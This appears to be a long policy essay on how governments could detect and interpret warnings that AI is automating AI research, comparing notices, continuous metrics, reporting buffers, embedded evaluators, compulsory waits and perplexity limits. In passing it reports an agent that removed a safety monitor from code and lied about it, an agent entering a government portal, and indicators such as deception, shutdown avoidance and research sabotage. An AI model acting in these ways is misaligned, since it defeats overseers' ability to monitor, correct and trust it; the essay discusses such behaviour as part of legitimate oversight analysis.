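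Observers could accept the same facts and still disagree about what they mean. One researcher at the workshop said that on well-chosen tasks, AI models could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a frontier company described using AI to generate around a thousand environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself. Some observers see this as the start of a feedback loop. Others think it is more like the move from machine code to modern programming languages, which also saved programmers a lot of work.

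Toner and colleagues concluded that new data may not resolve the disagreement, because the two sides start from different assumptions about how AI research works. An intelligence explosion could therefore be hard to detect in advance or to rule out.

True and important information can fail to settle the matter. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the official thinks the two views are equally likely to be right. People who expect an explosion would have put the chance that some company's model would by now lead half of the company's research at 90%. People who expect progress to level off would have put it at 80%, because they also expected a lot of automation first. Learning that the model does lead half of the research should raise the official's confidence in an explosion only from 50% to 53%.

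Other evidence could be more useful. Suppose the model had started to choose research directions as skillfully as the company's best scientists. If the first group had given this a 60% chance of happening by now and the second only 10%, it would raise the official's confidence in the first view to about 86%. An agency should therefore look for evidence on which the two groups made different predictions, and ask both groups to write their predictions down before the evidence arrives.

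This is a good reply to CSET's finding, and Toner and colleagues themselves expect better indicators to give a significantly clearer picture. But the reply works only if the two sides agree on what each view predicts. Someone who thinks computing power is the main bottleneck might say that a model with excellent ideas changes little if the company can't run more experiments. That person would see even the second observation as weak evidence of an explosion.

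The argument continued after more than a year of new data. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, noted in a 2026 report that Anthropic's benchmarks showed a speed-up, but that those of Epoch AI, an independent research organisation, still did not as of August. IFP also thought that full automation might only keep capabilities growing at their current rate. Part of the disagreement comes from using different benchmarks, so common tests could reduce it. But even if an agency had checked every figure in the notice, experts could still disagree about whether automation would speed up progress.

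An agency can still give ministers useful advice when its experts disagree. It could report that it had confirmed the company's figures, and that its advisers put the chance of a sharp acceleration within a year at between 10% and 60%. It could also report what the advisers agree on. Participants at the CSET workshop, for example, broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and that governments should start preparing.

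### From a test score to a level of risk

A developer might make its notice more concrete by attaching test results. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that such results are hard to translate into a level of risk. Benchmarks often miss important abilities, and researchers have only begun to work out how particular abilities could lead to harm. This makes it even harder to set a clear limit on a model's abilities.

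Suppose the model solves 85% of a set of research problems. The official then has to judge whether it would do as well on real projects, where nobody has prepared the problem or checked the answer. If it would, the official must also judge whether this would speed up the company's research much and, if so, whether the resulting models could cause serious harm despite the available defences. If the official can say only that the chance of a "yes" is between 20% and 80% for each of these three questions, the chance of serious harm is between about 1% and 51%. Measuring the original score more precisely would hardly narrow that range.

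Whether officials understand a warning also depends on what they consider dangerous. Barnett considers a model catastrophically dangerous if it could cause catastrophic harm itself, if it could substantially help to develop another model that could, or if someone could modify it to do either. The model in the notice might qualify because of its research ability alone. An official who looked only for direct dangers, such as help with biological weapons, could read the same notice and see no risk.

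Barnett adds that nobody knows how to measure whether a system could set off dangerous AI development by itself. He recommends acting early because governments might not realize they had passed a point of no return until afterwards. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for an international halt to the development of advanced AI. Whether early action is justified also depends on how its costs compare with the harm it might prevent, and he argues that his proposals, such as tracking AI chips, would cost relatively little now.

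His argument applies more to high scores than to low ones. A model that fails simple research tasks after a serious attempt to draw out its abilities probably can't run a laboratory, so a low score can reassure an official. High scores are harder to interpret because a model can do well on short, tidy problems and still fail to manage a week of ambiguous work, as Anthropic's staff found with Claude Opus 4.6.

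### Who would read the notice?

In the United States, the most likely reader of a warning is a small centre in the Commerce Department that tests frontier models. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, said the centre had $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and had stopped publishing its research. Its director lost the job in April within days of being hired, and the next one resigned a few months later.

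The centre does have access and expertise. It examines unreleased models from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to *Who is Arvind Raman?*, Financial Express' profile of the acting director. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that many people consider the centre's technical staff among the strongest in Washington.

But decision-makers may not use what the centre's experts know. The centre appears to have tested an Anthropic model days before the government forced the company to take it offline in June 2026. Transformer found that the evaluations seemed to have little influence on that decision, which came out of a struggle among people with access to the president. The centre's staff could therefore interpret the imagined notice correctly without affecting what the White House believed about it.

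The Trump administration has since tried to bring the centre closer to the White House. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. By November, former officials were describing an informal arrangement for the centre to report to a White House office, according to ABC News. Closer ties might get expert advice to senior officials more reliably and bring in more money. Critics fear that they could also lead officials to change or play down findings that the technology industry dislikes. As long as the centre publishes nothing, outsiders would struggle to tell whether this had happened.

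IFP considers policymakers "poorly equipped to measure, understand, and forecast" the pace of automated research. It recommends giving the centre at least $84 million a year and letting it advise senior officials and frontier companies directly. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported in July that a House bill would provide $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought the centre would eventually need about $100 million and proposed that amount in committee, but he withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need.

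If a technical employee cost $300,000 a year, including computing and overheads, the present budget would support about 33 people and IFP's figure would support 280. A team of 280 could send evaluators to several companies at once, repeat their tests and build a common set of measures. It would be much less able to settle the disagreement that CSET described. The money might also buy fewer experts than these estimates. Michael Kratsios, the White House's top science official, told Obernolte's committee that people with the right skills can easily earn more in the private sector.

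The UK institute has far more resources than the US centre. ABC News puts the US budget at about one-eighth of the British one, which implies roughly $80 million for the institute. IFP's recommendation would therefore bring the two budgets about level. Transformer reported a smaller funding gap in July, when it said the institute had almost six times the centre's funding and more than three times its staff. It also found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's technical reports on some of their 2026 models listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the UK institute and none discovered by the US centre.

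The institute has a direct route to the prime minister, because its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also his AI adviser. Members of Parliament have found it harder to reach. In September 2026, the House of Commons' Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director that for almost two months nobody had confirmed its July request for a meeting. The committee wanted evidence for an inquiry into AI and the future of work. When the institute did propose a date, members were away for the party conferences.

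The European Union's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, according to the European Commission. They include lawyers, economists and policy specialists, and the office also promotes AI research and applies other parts of the AI Act. The office can ask a developer for access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. A panel of independent scientists advises the office and can alert it to serious risks, so the office could ask outside experts to interpret a warning.

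Under California's SB 53, companies send summaries of their internal risks to the Office of Emergency Services, which spends most of its time on disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. The office has no right under the act to test companies' models. A different agency, the Department of Technology, reviews whether the act's definitions have kept up with the field. The emergency office knows how to coordinate many agencies in a crisis, but it would probably need outside experts to judge whether a company's report that AI was doing "half of our research" described a crisis.

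### Warnings held in separate offices

If several offices receive different information, each could understand its own part and still miss what the parts mean together. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 found this problem among American intelligence and law enforcement agencies. In July 2001, an FBI agent in Phoenix warned in a memo that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. In August, federal agents in Minnesota arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had little flying experience but had been learning to fly large jets. The CIA had followed one of the future hijackers to a meeting of suspected al-Qaeda members and learned by March 2000 that he had later flown to Los Angeles, but it did not put him on a watchlist until late August 2001.

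The Phoenix agent had addressed his memo to managers at FBI headquarters, who did not see it until after the attacks. The CIA's director heard about Moussaoui in August, in a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". He told the commission that he had seen no connection to al-Qaeda at the time.

The 9/11 Commission did not think the Phoenix memo would have uncovered the plot, though it might have led the FBI to take Moussaoui more seriously. Two days after the attacks, British officials passed on new intelligence that Moussaoui had attended an al-Qaeda training camp. The commission concluded that his case would almost certainly have drawn intense attention from senior officials if they had known this in August, when he was arrested.

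Evidence about automated research could be scattered in a similar way. California might receive a summary of how heavily a company's staff relied on a new internal model, while the European Commission learned how much computing power the company used to train it. CAISSI might have an unusually high test score for the same model, and an intelligence agency might know that foreign spies had become more interested in the company. Each fact could look routine to the office that held it, but all four together would be a good reason to send an evaluator.

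IFP recommends that the White House set clear roles for the US agencies that work on AI. This could help if the White House made one agency responsible for collecting the evidence, though California and the European Union would still have to agree to share what they knew.

The comparison with 2001 also has limits. The commission knew what had happened and could search the records for facts that pointed to it, while officials at the time had to pick those facts out of many other reports. The agencies in 2001 lacked specific facts about specific people, whereas an official with every fact about a company's research might still not know whether an intelligence explosion would follow.

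A notice about a specific event is easier to interpret than one about how a company does its research. In August 2026, OpenAI learned that one of its agents had entered an Australian government portal, and it told the Australian government on 10 September. These dates don't show how well officials understood the notice, but the government could check OpenAI's account against the portal's records. Officials who are told that a model leads half of a company's research have no such records to check, because all of the evidence is inside the company.

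### Is government capacity growing?

The UK gives some reason to think that governments are getting better at understanding warnings. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He relied on *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), in which the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

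Burnham also passed on the institute's doubts. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes him reading out the institute's conclusion, including the words "though remain highly uncertain". According to Inc. Russia, the letter listed several things that could slow progress, including shortages of computing power and training data, and models' difficulty interpreting ambiguous results. It also acknowledged that many of the statistics came from the developers' own assessments. A government office had therefore combined figures from two companies, explained their weaknesses and got its judgement to the head of government, which is much of what the official with the imagined notice would need.

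The prime minister announced a new AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. He is also offering the institute's expertise to other countries, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. This could help governments that can't hire their own specialists. In the US, House members from both parties have formed a caucus that plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress, though it depends on its members' contacts for information.

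Public discussion can still confuse different kinds of evidence. Burnham spoke to the committee about recursive self-improvement and a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that he said had been carried out with the help of AI. ITPro traced his remarks partly to the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete by itself had been doubling every eight months, and later in less than five. The finding is evidence that models are getting better at hacking, but it does not show how much of a company's research they do. The attack is not evidence that AI systems are improving themselves.

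The UK's progress convincingly shows that a government can explain uncertain evidence to its leaders, but less clearly that it can check that evidence, because the institute still relied on the companies for its main figures on automated research. Capacity has not clearly grown in the United States, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based. The American centre's budget was the same in 2026 as in the two years before, while its leaders kept changing and it stopped publishing reports.

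### Preparing without a prediction

A government could also rely less on interpreting a warning correctly. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) propose that governments plan for what they might need to be able to do, instead of trying to predict which crisis will happen. Defence planners already work this way. Here, "capability" means something a government can do, such as finding and shutting down an escaped model, not something an AI system can do.

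Influenza was at the top of the UK's national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the government's pandemic preparations did not allow for the way COVID-19 spread through people without symptoms. The assessment behind the register also leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have an annual likelihood below 1 in 100,000. Officials would struggle to include an intelligence explosion, because experts can't agree on its timing or likelihood.

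In the proposed method, planners first choose scenarios involving loss of control, concentrated power, and the use of AI in biological and cyber attacks. The scenarios for each threat differ on three yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone intended the harm, which gives eight combinations. Planners then list the actions a government might have to take. Raters judge whether each action would apply in each scenario, whether officials could take it in time without special preparation, and whether anything else could replace it. They also rate how well it would work and how much harm it might do to others.

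A government can then choose the abilities that suit its aims, which might be those that help in many scenarios without serious side effects or those that would matter most in the worst scenarios. In a pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules Mengesha and colleagues tried. But when they counted only abilities that could stop a crisis outright, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing a model already in use qualified in 32%.

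The pilot shows how the method works but is weak evidence for that ranking. Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of their 65 abilities, each once or twice, and their own team assigned the scores. They say they do not hold strongly to the results.

Using this method, the official with the imagined notice would ask what the government would need to be able to do if the company's models improved as much in the next year as they had in the past three. Civil servants can answer that without deciding whether an explosion is coming, which experts can't determine. Someone would have to test the company's unreleased models, explain the results to ministers and tell allied governments. If no office could do one of these things, the government could start to fix that while the experts continued to disagree.

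A government that received a warning would still need some ability to interpret the evidence. Mengesha and colleagues recommend revising plans whenever conditions cross agreed signposts, and someone has to decide when that has happened. They also preferred scenarios with a clear trigger or visible harm, which are easier to plan for. But the share of research done by a model could rise from a fifth to a half without a clear trigger or visible harm. Planners could add a scenario in which a company's research speeds up for a year, nobody outside the company sees any harm, and the government's own advisers disagree about what the speedup means.

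## Would other designs fail less often?

Better plans would make a government more prepared for a crisis, but they would not make a warning arrive on time. Most of the failures described so far arise when a developer judges whether its own models have crossed a single threshold, and sends a notice only if it decides they have. Lawmakers could instead collect figures continuously, lower the reporting threshold, or require the developer to prove that it is still below the threshold. They could also place outside evaluators in the company, or write rules that apply without any declaration.

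Each of these designs needs testing against the same five failures: no one declares that the threshold has been crossed, a developer evades the trigger, the notice leaks, officials don't believe it, or officials misunderstand it.

### Collecting figures all the time

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a separate paper from the one that modelled an intelligence explosion. The figures would come from tests of models, staff surveys, company accounts and records of daily work. The paper names four metrics as promising for confidential reports to governments:

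| Metric | What a rise could mean | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power's share of research spending | AI systems are doing work that people used to do | The company may just be running larger training runs or paying more for chips |
| Share of computing power that the company's own AI agents use | More of the research runs on AI labour | Customer demand and more efficient models also change the share |
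| AI involvement in major decisions, such as launching a training run | People are handing over control of the research | Staff have to judge "involvement" and may play it down |
| Incidents in which AI systems subvert the research, for example by sabotaging an experiment | The work needs closer oversight | Unclear instructions can look like subversion, and systems may hide real attempts |

The metrics are more useful together. Suppose a company spends $3 billion a year on research staff and $7 billion on computing power for research, which is 70% of the total. The next year it spends the same on staff and $14 billion on computing power, so the share rises to 82%. Larger training runs alone could explain that rise. But if the company's own agents used $1 billion of the computing power in the first year and $6 billion in the second, AI systems are probably doing much more of the research.

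Two of the other metrics concern whether people can keep up with the work AI systems produce. Time-tracking software could show researchers moving from writing code to reviewing AI-written code, which Chan and colleagues would count as strong evidence of automation. Companies could also track how often AI-written code and analyses have defects, and how closely someone had checked that work. The number of researchers is a less reliable metric, because human labour may become more valuable until no tasks need people.

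With regular reports, an undeclared threshold crossing matters less, because the government receives the figures whether or not the developer thinks anything important has happened. A developer would also gain little by splitting progress into small steps, since the steps would add up in the figures. Officials would have less reason to complain of false alarms, because quarterly figures don't imply that anything is wrong.

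But most of the metrics record automation that has already happened. They may also change little even when research speeds up sharply. In the speed-up formula from the previous section, raising the automated share of working time from 90% to 95% with an instant model doubles research speed, from 10 to 20 times what it would be without automation.

Companies would collect most of the figures themselves and could understate automation to keep governments from intervening. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent organisations check the results or run the surveys.

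A leak would do more harm than it would under a system of single notices, because the reports would contain more and arrive more often. How a company divides its computing power is especially sensitive, and in 2024 many developers stopped disclosing how much computing power they used for their models' initial training. Governments could ask for industry-wide totals, but these can hide a large change at one company. If AI did 20% of the research at five equally large companies and one of them jumped to 60%, the average would rise only to 28%.

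A RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, supports combining several imperfect signals over looking for one definitive measure. It also recommends concrete triggers for reassessing plans, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. To apply the second trigger, officials would still have to determine what quantity "more than half" refers to.

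Sarma and colleagues add that a single company may not want to share automation data if its rivals share nothing. A law covering every large developer would remove that objection, but not the fear of a leak.

### Turning the figures into a warning level

An official who received 14 sets of figures from each of five companies every quarter could easily miss the important change. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, borrows a remedy called Indications and Warning from intelligence agencies. Analysts first list indicators, behaviours that would be signs of the danger. An indicator becomes an indication once someone documents that the behaviour has occurred. The indications together determine a warning level.

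The institute designed its version for loss of control, in which people can no longer stop or correct an AI system. Its seven indicators include deception, attempts to avoid shutdown, and taking resources without permission. Level 0 means nobody has observed any of them. At level 1 they appear only in research, at level 2 in isolated cases of real use, and at level 3 in a consistent pattern. Level 4 includes widespread incidents and measurable harm. At level 5, people have lost control and corrective measures do not work.

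A version for automated research would need different indicators. They might include agents choosing experiments without approval, a company's own agents using more computing power than its customers do, and progress that extra staff and computing power can't explain. An official could understand a rise from level 2 to level 3 without studying every figure, and each level could trigger a response, such as a request for evidence or a visit from an evaluator.

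However, the levels bring back some of the vagueness of a single threshold. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor from code and lied about it. Analysts could disagree about whether this was an isolated incident, which belongs at level 2, or whether the lie was strategic concealment, which belongs at level 4.

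A list of indicators also does not protect a government whose analysts have already made up their minds. Israel's military intelligence had many indications of war in October 1973 and explained them away. The method would be safer if each level had a required response that a sceptical adviser could not cancel alone.

The institute ran two tabletop exercises before proposing the method. The exercises tested how well participants understood loss of control, but did not show that warning levels would lead officials to respond sooner.

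### Setting the reporting threshold lower

A government could keep the single notice but ask for it earlier. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) recommends this in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, for a scenario in which the US government takes over the development of very powerful AI. She proposes a significant buffer between the capabilities that staff must report and those that would require a pause. Staff would also report on a regular schedule and whenever effective compute had grown by a set amount, so they would still send some reports even if they failed to notice a dangerous capability.

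Her reports would go from technical teams to the leaders of one government project. Both groups would have the same employer, and the leaders could demand more evidence. A private company would have more reason to wait before reporting to a government. A buffer would still help in that case, because the company has less to fear from a notice that leads only to questions.

Anthropic's best private estimate of its acceleration was already just under two in mid-August 2026, and it declared the twofold threshold met on 10 November. If a buffer had required Anthropic to notify the government at 1.5, and it had reported its private estimate honestly, the notice might have come at least 12 weeks earlier.

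That buffer would be of little use for Anthropic now. Lawmakers who wanted notice before the next danger point would need to set a new threshold below it. For example, if they would need to act at a fivefold pace, they could require notice at a threefold pace.

A buffer makes an error less serious, because a notice that comes two months after AI crosses the lower threshold may still come before it crosses the higher one. But a buffer doesn't make a vague threshold clear. Officials would find it no easier to tell whether AI had made research 1.5 times as fast than whether it had made research twice as fast.

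Developers could also hold their measured progress just below the new threshold. The cluster of US mergers just below the reporting threshold moved whenever that threshold did, and developers might respond the same way. They would have less reason to do so if crossing the lower threshold led only to a request for information.

Earlier notices would also be more frequent, and some would concern models that never came near the higher threshold, which would damage officials' trust. To limit that damage, a notice could report "our best estimate is 1.5" and make no claim about danger, so that it would still be true if progress later slowed.

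Some changes would be too urgent for a quarterly report. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a US system that sends the most urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials before anything else. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. A similar channel could carry news that a model had escaped. It would do little to get a notice about a gradual speed-up out sooner, because the delay there comes from deciding whether to send anything.

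### Making the developer prove that it is below the threshold

If the burden of proof is reversed, a threshold counts as crossed unless the developer shows that its models are still below it. The developer then gains nothing by leaving the question open, and a vague threshold becomes a problem for the developer instead of the public.

Suppose the law set the threshold at a doubled pace and required 95% confidence intervals. METR's estimate for Anthropic was 1.9, and the upper end of its interval was 2.8, 47% higher. With the same proportional margin of error, a developer could rule out a doubling only while its best estimate was below about 1.36 (2 / 1.47). Cutting the margin to 20% with better evidence would raise that limit to about 1.67. This would give the developer a reason to improve its measurements, which it lacks when uncertainty works in its favour.

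This design would have produced a notice in February 2026, because Anthropic could not cleanly rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed its threshold. The government would have avoided the risk of a missed warning, but METR's later review suggests that the notice would have been a false alarm.

It could face the same choice with every new model. Once a developer's tests are too easy for its models, the notice could become permanent. A law could require a fresh estimate each time and also add a higher threshold once companies can no longer rule out that their models have reached the old one.

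Reversing the burden of proof could also make the evidence worse, because a developer that uses a low score as its proof has more to gain from a weak test. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that Meta or xAI would find difficult to game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept a separate policy. Outsiders would have to run or repeat the important tests.

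Developers could instead be required to prove that their safeguards are good enough. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes checkpoints at which developers must make a positive case for safety before continuing a project. OpenAI likewise proposed on 30 November that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond successive capability thresholds. These requirements would govern what a company may do after crossing a threshold, but someone would still have to determine whether the company had crossed it.

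Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubt that regulators can judge such cases. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably determine a model's future dangers (Common Dreams, 2026). If they are right, a strict regulator would never accept a developer's proof, making the rule a ban in effect, while a lenient one would accept weak proof and give a dangerous project official approval. The objection is weaker when failure to prove safety leads only to a notice, because a mistaken notice does far less harm than a mistaken ban.

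### What happened to the pledge on embedded evaluators?

Outsiders working inside a company could see that it had crossed a threshold, even if the company did not want to declare it. In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess finished models and the training process. Anthropic committed to the plan, and OpenAI then did the same.

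Anthropic announced the first full arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that they had the same level of access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and that staff could share information with METR much as they would with a colleague. The METR employees could not access customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture.

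Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories set out beforehand, and METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. This is an improvement on the review of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had the right to block.

Most evaluators have less freedom. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, carries out narrow investigations and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. In October, METR was the only organisation in the top tier.

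Negotiations before the announcement had been difficult. CNA, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared that trade secrets would leak. To judge the risk, an evaluator may need the information a company most wants to protect. thezvi concludes that the companies are doing good things but have not delivered everything that "employee-like access" promised.

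METR's November report is good evidence that the design can work, because the team published its finding of a near-doubling without waiting for Anthropic's declaration. Despite the redactions, the report also gave outside confirmation to an official who suspected Anthropic of exaggerating for publicity.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Those examiners work for the regulator, whereas Anthropic chose METR, which has no general duty to tell a government what it finds. The September pledge also doesn't include measuring how much research AI systems do, although METR took on that task. A law could assign evaluators the task, let the government appoint them, and require them to report a crossing directly to it.

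Evaluators might also help prevent misunderstanding, because someone who has sat with a company's researchers can tell officials what the company means by "half of our research". But the supply of such people is limited. Placing six evaluators at each of five companies would take 30 people, and governments already struggle to hire people with the same skills. If METR supplied all of them, its mistakes would affect the assessment of every company.

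### Would a compulsory wait remove the need for a declaration?

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes five principles for a law on frontier AI: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole. The speed limit is a wait between training a new model and using it to help build the next one.

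The wait would initially last 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that safety work would be exempt. The rule would apply even if the developer said or believed that its model was bad at research. It would also give evaluators time to study a new model before it influenced its successor.

Anthropic announced a 14-day version for itself on the same day. The Straits Times reported that the company "will adopt" the wait, while Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) described the rule as already in effect. Neither report names a model that has completed the wait, so it is safest to describe the rule as an announced policy. Anthropic has also postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model until at least January. Diario TI reported that Amodei presented the company's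 voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic could change the rule or drop it.

A wait delays research by less than its own length, because staff can go on using the previous model. Suppose the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one did, and the wait lasts *w* days. In those *w* days, staff do work that would have taken *w*/*s* days with the new model. The delay is therefore

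*w* × (1 − 1/*s*)

as long as the next model takes longer than the wait to build.

| Speed-up from the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 5 times | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

At present, a 14-day wait would hardly slow a company that takes several months to build each model, but it would matter more if that cycle became very short. The proposed law's 90-day wait would put a real limit on a runaway loop, allowing about four rounds a year in which each new model helps to build the next. Anthropic's 14-day wait would limit it only very loosely, allowing 26 rounds.

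Lawmakers would still have to set a threshold for which models the rule covered. CNA reports that Anthropic's wait applies to each model that "advances the frontier". This could mean the frontier of Anthropic's own models or of the whole industry, and whether a model advances it could depend on the benchmark. According to Diario TI, the proposed law would cover a model that is much more capable, so a developer might release a series of small improvements and argue that none was large enough. Counting every change since the last model that completed the wait would prevent this, as a cumulative baseline does for re-testing.

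A simpler rule could cover every new model trained with more than a fixed amount of computation. That would leave less room for argument, but it would delay some harmless models and miss gains from better tools.

The exemption for safety work creates another boundary, between safety research and work that makes models more capable. A new model that writes better tests for dangerous behaviour is doing safety research, but the same tests might help a company train a more capable successor. Someone would need to see what staff asked the model to do, and an embedded evaluator would be well suited to that job.

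Amodei would also tie risk assessments to events that a company can hardly overlook, such as starting to train a frontier model or to use one internally. An evaluator could confirm from company records when these events happened. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer can argue about whether internal use has become "extensive".

### Could perplexity provide a common threshold?

In his 22 November essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a common measure for comparing models and setting limits on them. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it did not see in training. A lower score means better predictions.

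OpenAI publishes the logarithm of the score, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and has since dropped below 0.8. New abilities appeared as it fell, but nobody knew in advance which would appear at which score. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, the company's models began to solve open mathematics problems after an upgrade to a model that scored about 0.76. Pachocki expects more new abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

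Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits they will not cross until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. On 30 November, OpenAI adopted the idea as company policy, describing perplexity as the most promising basis for shared thresholds when used alongside other evaluations. One attraction is that nobody would have to work out how much of a speed-up was due to AI, because the limit would be the same whether people or AI systems had made the improvement.

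Pachocki himself lists serious weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* reproduces. One is that laboratories train and test their models on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. They can also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 100 tokens and has an average log score of 0.8, while another splits it into 80 tokens and averages 1.0. Both total 80, so the models predict the passage equally well, but the second appears worse because its average is higher. Measuring the score per character would solve that problem, though not the differences in training data.

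The main test would also be hard for a regulator to use. The Vanguard USA reports that the published figures come from OpenAI's internal code. Rivals could not take the same test unless OpenAI shared that code, and they could then train later models on it. A neutral body would have to keep a secret test set and run every developer's models on it.

Perplexity also does not capture gains from reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in many steps before answering. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that the score changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A perplexity limit would have missed most of what OpenAI's models gained in that time. It could also encourage developers to improve reasoning and tools, which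 it would not count.

Another weakness is that nobody knows how low the score can go. A fall from 0.8 to 0.7 would cover a third of the distance to the minimum if the lowest possible score were 0.5, but two-thirds if it were 0.65. Regulators therefore could not tell from the numbers alone how much buffer a limit left.

The proposal still lacks details it would need to become a rule. Pachocki set no first limit and no date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that he did not specify the monitoring milestone or who would verify it. The Vanguard USA found no mention in the essay or in TechCrunch's report on it of any other developer agreeing to the proposal.

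Amodei would let a qualified agency such as CAISSI, the small US testing centre, set the capability thresholds for pacing, but he suggests no values for them. OpenAI has offered a measure but hasn't proposed a number either.

### Too weak, too easy to capture, or too costly?

Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, thinks waits of 60 to 90 days are still too short. According to Common Dreams, he told TechCrunch that nothing in Amodei's proposals would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The delays in the table support his view for the next few generations of models. His criticism is less convincing for the pacing principle, which would let regulators block training altogether, though the strength of that principle depends on thresholds that nobody has set.

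Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, and to pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. A pause avoids many of the problems with warnings because no one has to judge when a model has learned to do research. But the permanent ban would have those problems, since someone would have to decide when a system had surpassed human abilities.

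Other critics worry about who would control the rules. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei has no plan for holding the regulators accountable. According to Freedom Bunker, he also complains that rules for companies with large legal teams would let the current leaders write them and shut out newcomers. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, which would protect most startups but not one about to become a serious competitor.

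Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but distrusts Anthropic. He points out that the only federal bill the company has supported is its own weaker draft, and predicts that it will oppose strong laws in practice. He suggests that someone write the bill Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic backs it.

Designs that depend on expert judgement, such as a reversed burden of proof or an extendable wait, are especially vulnerable to capture. A fixed wait and a public formula give officials fewer decisions to get wrong, but companies can still influence the definitions. Capture would be easier to notice if the government could choose the evaluators and the evaluators could publish disagreements.

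Competition is the other common objection. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was preparing to slow down. It also cites Amodei's estimate that the top American laboratories are usually only a few months apart and usually lead Chinese models by six to 12 months at most. A company that waits alone could therefore lose its position quickly. A law covering every American developer would deal with the domestic part of this problem.

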